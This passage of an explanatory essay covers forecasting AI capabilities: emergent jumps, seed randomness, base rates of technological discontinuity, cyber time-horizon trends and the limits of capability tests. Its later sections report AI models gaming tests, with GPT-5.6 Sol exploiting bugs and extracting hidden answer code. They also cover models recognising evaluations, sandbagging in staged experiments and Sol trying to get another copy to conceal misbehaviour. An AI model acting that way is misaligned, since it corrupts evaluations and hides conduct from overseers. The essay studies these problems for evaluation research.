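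Unlike small networks that grok, large language models usually haven't fitted all their training text. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might still have fitted some patterns in the text, such as addition, and so grok those. That is a guess, and grokking in a small network is weak evidence about a large one.

Induction heads are closer to everyday language models. An *attention head* is a component that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. For example, a discharge letter might mention "Dr Okafor" in its first line and later use the word "Dr" again. One head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Dr". A second head, the *induction head*, finds the word with that mark and copies it. The two heads form a small *circuit*, a group of components that does one job, and it lets the model continue a pattern that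 has appeared only once.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form during a short window of training, when the model also gets much better at using the text it is given. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and small models trained on different data showed the same pattern. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that, in a simpler experiment, loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

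Abrupt changes can still have regular causes. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that in a simplified setting the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of text the model reads, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism of scoring, measures what happens inside the models instead, and still finds discontinuous changes.

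The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, a public set of models with copies saved throughout training, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The later copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so each jump happened within about 0.7% of training.

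Baherwani and colleagues then took the copy of the model from just before the leap and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from just after the leap. This recovered most of the missing performance. So a model can score close to zero on a task while having nearly everything it needs to do it, and an ordinary test won't show how near it is to succeeding.

Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that would explain why overall loss stays smooth if circuits form suddenly. If language consists of a great many small skills, and a model learns each one abruptly but at a different time, the average over all of them looks smooth. The model can't do a task that needs several of these skills until it has learned the last of them. On this view, both sides of the 2022–23 dispute were partly right, though Schaeffer and colleagues treat the idea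 as an open question.

### Identical runs that end differently

Training starts from random numbers, which a *seed* determines. Two runs with the same design, data and settings but different seeds can produce models with different abilities. Researchers often ignore this because large runs are too expensive to repeat.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times each, using different random seeds. One task was addition, with numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the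 worst-predicted token in each answer, so the effect Schaeffer described doesn't fully explain them.

Some runs succeeded at model sizes well below those at which success became the most common result. For addition, some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or as few as two heads per layer, but a majority succeeded only at larger sizes. A developer who trained one model at each size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be to gain the ability.

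Training only one model of each size can mislead. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of acquiring an ability, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. A developer that trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing only the large model succeed, which would look like a threshold between medium and large. If the developer retrained the medium model with a new seed, it would have an even chance of gaining the ability that the first version lacked, so safety tests on the first version wouldn't settle whether the second has the ability.

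Zhao and colleagues also experimented on Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter version in 80 ways, then trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups by score, and above 20%, they all scored around the guessing rate of 25% or better. A version three times as large succeeded consistently with the 10% mixture. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the copies shared most of their original training and the split largely reflected whether they had learned to answer with a valid option.

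If larger models acquire each ability more reliably, randomness should matter less for old abilities as models grow. It would still matter for the newest and hardest abilities, which safety testers care about most.

### How often small models predict large ones

Jumps are only one reason a forecast can fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict test scores from loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the other 28 jumped, but others got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or showed too much noise or no trend, so it would be wrong to call the whole group emergent.

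Small choices by the experimenters also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and they give three examples in which the trends differed. For example, scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better. The data come from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may make prediction more reliable. For now, developers can't assume that a smooth trend on one task will carry over to another.

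*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to estimate how capable a future model must be to do a task without *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on that task. Fine-tuning makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and the more examples the researchers use, the weaker those models can be. The researchers fit a formula to this shift and extrapolate it to the case with no fine-tuning.

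A developer could apply the same idea to a dangerous task by trying to teach the task to a current model. If a few examples are enough, the next model may not need any. The method works only for tasks that someone has thought of. It also draws out more of a model's ability than simple prompting does, and that difference matters for capability tests generally.

### Forecasting an ability before it arrives

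Early warning of a capability would be most useful while a model is still training, before anyone has connected it to anything. Howe (2026) tries to provide this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. He trained 30 tiny transformers (the standard design for language models), differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language full of repeated passages. He wanted to forecast when the models would learn to copy those passages with an induction head. As an early sign, he used the other head in the circuit, which marks each word with the one before it.

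The 30 models formed the early head in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Copying appeared a median of 975 steps after the early head formed, which was about 15% of the training done by then.

An alarm based on loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so in practice it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a method gives anyone time to act.

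Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within the window in all 15 of the others. He then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models. The forecasts were right for all 10 runs with a wider network and for 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language. However, the timing wasn't very hard to predict. In the original 30 runs, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps.

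Howe also tested for false alarms on models that couldn't acquire the ability, either because all repetition had been removed from their training text or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these runs.

He then designed a harder language in which looking at the previous word was useful even when there was nothing to copy. The early head now formed in every model, and the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. The circuit had been a sign of the coming ability only because it had no other use in the first language.

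Howe revised the alarm to sound only when the early head and the first faint signs of copying appeared at the same check. This gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps. With only 10 runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The fixed lead of 975 steps didn't hold either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the sign and the ability more than doubled. In 80 earlier runs, he found that the sign tended to appear after about 84% of the steps it took to reach the ability. A forecast based on that proportion then worked in all five new runs. Nobody knows why the proportion is so stable.

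Public models offer some support for the order of events. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another open family, the early head formed before the models could copy. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned to copy after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the method predicts differences between runs.

His work on grokking was more discouraging. A forecasting method with a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs failed when he changed the training method. Another signal seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but it turned out to detect mostly his own interventions. A company that changes its training recipe for every new model would probably have similar problems with forecasting.

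Other recent studies address somewhat different questions. According to Howe, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) use settings such as batch size and context length to predict when induction heads will form, so the predicted time is the same for every run with the same settings. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) look for mathematical signatures that precede abrupt changes, but Howe notes that they do not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

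Howe's study is a single-author preprint that tested one ability, whose early circuit was already known, on one consumer graphics card. He recorded his predictions in advance in his own public repository, which is good practice but doesn't replace independent replication. He says he hasn't shown that the method would work on the largest models. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known early circuit, and large developers don't train blocked copies of their models to check for false alarms.

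Even a method that worked would give fairly short warning. If Howe's proportions held in a 90-day training run, an alarm on day 50 would mean the ability should arrive between about day 55 and day 68. That would give the developer time to pause training and test a saved copy, but it wouldn't be nearly enough for the hospital's safety committee, which needed four months to restrict its assistant.

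## Progress trends and how well forecasters have read them

Forecasting an ability within a single training run gives a few weeks' warning at best, but trends across many models could give much more. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months for two years, a government can estimate what next year's systems will do before anyone has trained them. This works only while progress follows the trend, so it matters how often technologies have jumped well above their trends.

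### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a *discontinuity* by how many years early a piece of progress arrived. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, researchers first fit a straight line or an exponential curve to past progress. For a straight line, the size of the jump is

(new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since the last value

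Suppose a technology measured 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero years, because the technology has only caught up with its old trend.

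How far ahead of its time a technology appears depends heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump *robust* only when a researcher judges that it clearly broke from an established trend. That judgement is subjective, but some such check is necessary because almost any new point will miss a line drawn through a few scattered ones.

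### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this method to 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than a hundred. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

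These numbers make large jumps look more common than they are, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs, then studied those for which it could find data. About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a robust jump of over a century, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately puts the rate of large jumps at about 4 technologies in 50, and says even this may be too high.

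A base rate also needs a time period. The trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would be about a 1% chance per decade. But some of them include long stretches of ancient history with poor data, which pull the average down. I find either figure hard to apply to a technology that is a few decades old.

The kind of measure made a large difference:

| What the trend measures | Example | Trends studied | Trends with a jump of over 100 years |
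|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 11 |
| A basic physical property | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
| Anything else | Total books produced | 8 | 1 |

Single features jumped much more often than measures of how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, and penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Six trends are too few to prove a rule, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many other steps must follow a technical breakthrough before it changes much. Sometimes, though, a single feature matters most. A bomb that fits in one aircraft and destroys a city changes warfare whatever it costs per unit of energy.

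Two of the case studies are about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was not a jump of that size either, although that comparison relies on only two years of earlier results. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AGI will bring a large jump and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

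Progress in a technology can also speed up permanently. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a breakthrough in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would have been more wrong each year.

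### Why a ten-year jump is the wrong test for AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a *time horizon* for cyberattacks. This is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

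At that rate, ten years of progress is about 25 doublings, so a ten-year jump would mean completing tasks nearly 50 million times as long, which no model is likely to come close to doing. A model that could handle tasks four times as long as expected would be only 9.4 months ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity. But a move from two-hour tasks to eight-hour ones could matter a great deal to whoever defends the hypothetical hospital's network. For a trend this fast, it makes more sense to compare a jump with the time people need to respond than with a fixed number of years.

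### Three measures of AI progress in 2026

In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained computer systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of how long the rest would take. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. With that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

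The estimated trend has changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 per year. The February estimate of 4.7 months is a factor of 5.9 per year. Anyone planning on the earlier figure would have expected less than half as much growth over the year.

Then, in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose well above both trends. AISI counts their gains in cyber capability among the largest it has seen, but it could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

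The earlier trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The most recent part of the trend is much less certain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could therefore tell that the model was above the trend, but not by how much.

METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons on software engineering, which is a broader skill than hacking. AISI calculates that METR's horizon at 80% success doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. So the same model was close to the trend in general software work and far above it in cyberattacks. This contrast is only suggestive, because one new model seldom moves a fitted line much, and a test with too few hard tasks would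 hide a larger jump.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
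| METR's data, as AISI reads them | Software | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 (4 with Mythos Preview) |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

The recent estimates are fairly close, and the two series that have a longer history or an earlier estimate both suggest acceleration. But every estimate depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares its usual limit with one of 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. For example, a doubling time of five months under the usual limit would shorten to about three months under the higher one.

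The token budget also changes how capable the best models appear. Their time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals about 13 months of progress. Two competent testers using different budgets could therefore disagree by a year about how far AI has advanced.

A trend drawn with one point per model can also miss improvements between versions of the same model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

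### The December test

AISI had published no newer doubling time by late October, and the latest evidence comes from a single test on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

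AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a new cyber range, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

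The jump from no successes to only successes could reflect either a discontinuity or steady improvement, because solving a range is scored as all-or-nothing. Knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed would help distinguish the two.

AISI has better evidence that the models worked in a new way. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This could be a new ability, or an older one that nobody had seen because the earlier ranges had a planted route. A model that could find that route had no need to invent a harder one. Running older models on Zero Energy and studying their failed attempts would help settle this.

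The result is also hard to place on a trend because some conditions made the task easier than AISI had planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start, nobody was defending the network, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. But a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

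AISI also said that there is no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a slowdown would not show in the trend until it had begun, and eight months is a short time from which to judge an acceleration.

### How forecasters have done

AISI's forecasts have been too low. AISI said that cyber progress in 2026 outran its forecasts, even though it kept revising them upwards during the year, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* in the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* that no model had originally been expected to pass until the following year.

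A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction should adjust by more than the latest result seems to require. AISI's misses are good evidence that people underestimated AI's progress in hacking, but weaker evidence about other fields. Surprises are also more likely to be reported, since a cyber range that no model solves for a year doesn't make headlines.

In an older and much-cited miss, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on several benchmarks. The best MATH score was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. A Google model given extra training on mathematical text reached 50% by mid-2022, roughly three years early. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on making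 image classifiers resist pictures designed to fool them.

Forecasts of very fast progress have been wrong too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the middle of that year. The leading models scored about 75% in August and just over 80% in November, so the forecast was at least several months too early. That error is much smaller than the one on MATH, but the forecast also covered only a few months.

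The MATH forecasters seem to have extended a slow trend without considering that a developer might decide to work on the problem. Outsiders can't easily avoid this kind of mistake, because a company's decision to train for a skill doesn't show up in past scores. They could ask developers what they plan to train for, which might be more useful than another year of data.

Some forecasts are easier because the ability already exists somewhere. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, so its developers can't reliably enforce limits on how people use it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as a leading closed model from February, and matched one from November 2025 on the longer cyber ranges. This put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in AISI's earlier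 tests.

That lag gives the hospital a usable warning. If it holds, an unrestricted model will be able to do to a test network in about half a year what a restricted model can do today. The warning depends on someone testing the restricted model properly and publishing the result, and it gets shorter as open models catch up.

### When the average looks smooth

Broad measures such as the Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combine results from many benchmarks into one score. This is useful because no single test decides the result, but it can also hide a jump in one ability. Suppose an index averages 20 tests, each scored out of 100. A new model gains one point on 19 of them and 80 points on the last, which measures the ability to break into hospital networks. The average rises by about five points. If that is a normal year's progress, the index looks on trend despite the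 80-point jump.

Real results are uneven in this way even within one field. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of short cyber challenge. The success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks, and only from 51% to 52% for evading detection. The average of the three rose by about seven points, which doesn't show how much the gains differed.

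The flat result on evasion may be the most useful of the three for network defenders, because it suggests that watching for intruders still works. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A forecast for "cyber capability" as a whole is therefore a poor guide to any particular attack, and it seems better to track the few most harmful abilities separately.

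Forecasters can accurately predict a dangerous ability without predicting AI's influence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a similar point from AISI, that real attackers would have to get past a public model's safeguards, gain a first foothold in the network and avoid or outpace anyone watching it.

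How much those obstacles help depends on the target. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A hospital that fixes serious flaws within hours and has staff watching its network at night could get through several more doublings without much harm, but one with old machines that nobody can patch may already have been exposed to April's models. Its managers could not have learned this from any capability trend.

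## What capability tests can miss

Trends in AI progress are all measured with tests. CSET noted that tests can generally show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model may fail simply because the instruction was vague, a tool was missing or it had bad luck. Bengio and colleagues add that results depend heavily on the exact prompt and examples.

A model that can do a task may still fail every attempt in a test by chance. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 39% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing six times in a row, so six failures can't rule out a success rate of nearly 40% at the usual 95% confidence. After a hundred straight failures, the upper limit is about 3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying. These limits apply only to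 the conditions of the test, and a better prompt might raise *p*.

### One model, two scores

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

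The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that shows a model each turn of the game and passes back its move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when a session gets long. A person playing under the Standard harness's conditions would have a notebook but no memory of their earlier thinking.

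ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the comparable figure because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

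The higher score is the better guide to Astra's capability, and reaching it doesn't require an unusual setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company's products, such as ChatGPT, already keep a model's reasoning and condense long histories.

More reasoning effort did not reliably raise Astra's score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". On the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% at "none". A team that tested it on the Standard harness at "low" would have reported less than a fifth of its best score.

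### When the hard tasks run out

Like AISI's cyber tasks, too few of METR's software tasks are hard enough for the strongest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data barely show where that crossing is. In May 2026, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

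According to a March note by METR (2026), the collection had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. METR also found that, for recent models, other reasonable choices of curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The horizon also describes mainly software work. A January note by METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only about 10 to 24 minutes on on-screen work. The headline figure is therefore a poor basis for planning at a hospital whose assistant clicks through old booking forms.

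GPT-5.6 Sol posed a problem that longer tasks alone wouldn't solve. In June, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

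| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The standard rule makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with engineering skill it may not have, although finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and one the hospital's security staff would want to know about.

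Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. The highest would have made it an enormous leap. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That inference is sensible, but it could easily miss a sudden jump because it partly assumes that progress has stayed near the trend.

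METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

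*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models reach about one human working week on the updated chart. If that is right, METR will soon need tasks that take people several weeks. Paying experts to complete enough of those would be expensive, so testers will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

### Models that recognise a test

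A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that this awareness became more common during 2025. Leading models showed it in outside experiments and in developers' tests before release. In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a set of nonsensical tasks might be there to see whether it would mark them complete without doing them. In 2026, METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

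Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. The evidence that models deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is narrower. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The experiments show that models can sandbag in staged conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests. If it does happen in ordinary tests, the errors would probably be largest in tests for dangerous abilities, because a high score on those tests can lead to restrictions.

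Researchers often check whether a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, so they can miss recognition that the model doesn't write down. Developers could train models not to behave this way, but Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising evasive behaviour can also teach a model to evade monitoring. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training that penalises models for what they write in their reasoning.

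METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says a standard test before release cannot show whether a model misbehaves less or only hides it better, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

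### When a good score overstates the effect

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is, partly because the test questions may have been in its training data. Bengio and colleagues say most developers do not track or disclose this. Tests can miss harmful changes too. In a study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. If a vendor made the hospital's assistant friendlier, its old test results might no longer be a good guide to its advice.

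The largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with hazardous laboratory skills found much less benefit than written tests had suggested. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so such filters don't explain the result.

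Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in these conditions, but only weak evidence that AI help had no effect.

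Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

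Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected much more, predicting on average that 27% of people would complete the sequence with AI and 12% without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

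Another possible explanation is that participants did not get the most out of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better in the cell-culture task, so more use alone might not have helped. The written tests probably overstated what beginners could achieve, and the trial probably understated what skilled users could.

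The trial also used models that are now old. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and it can't establish how much GPT-6 Astra would help the same people. The trial does show that a high score on a written test is not enough to estimate a practical effect.

The same gap may exist in software work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

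### What better testing recovers

Repeated testing finds abilities that appear only some of the time. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the ability, while six runs have a 12% chance. More runs won't reveal an ability if the model always fails the task under a given set-up.

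A larger set of tasks can also make estimates more precise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This significantly narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models, but by May the new tasks were also too easy to measure those models well.

Stronger elicitation can reveal abilities that a test would miss however many times it was repeated. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score,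 but ARC Prize's own results for Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction.

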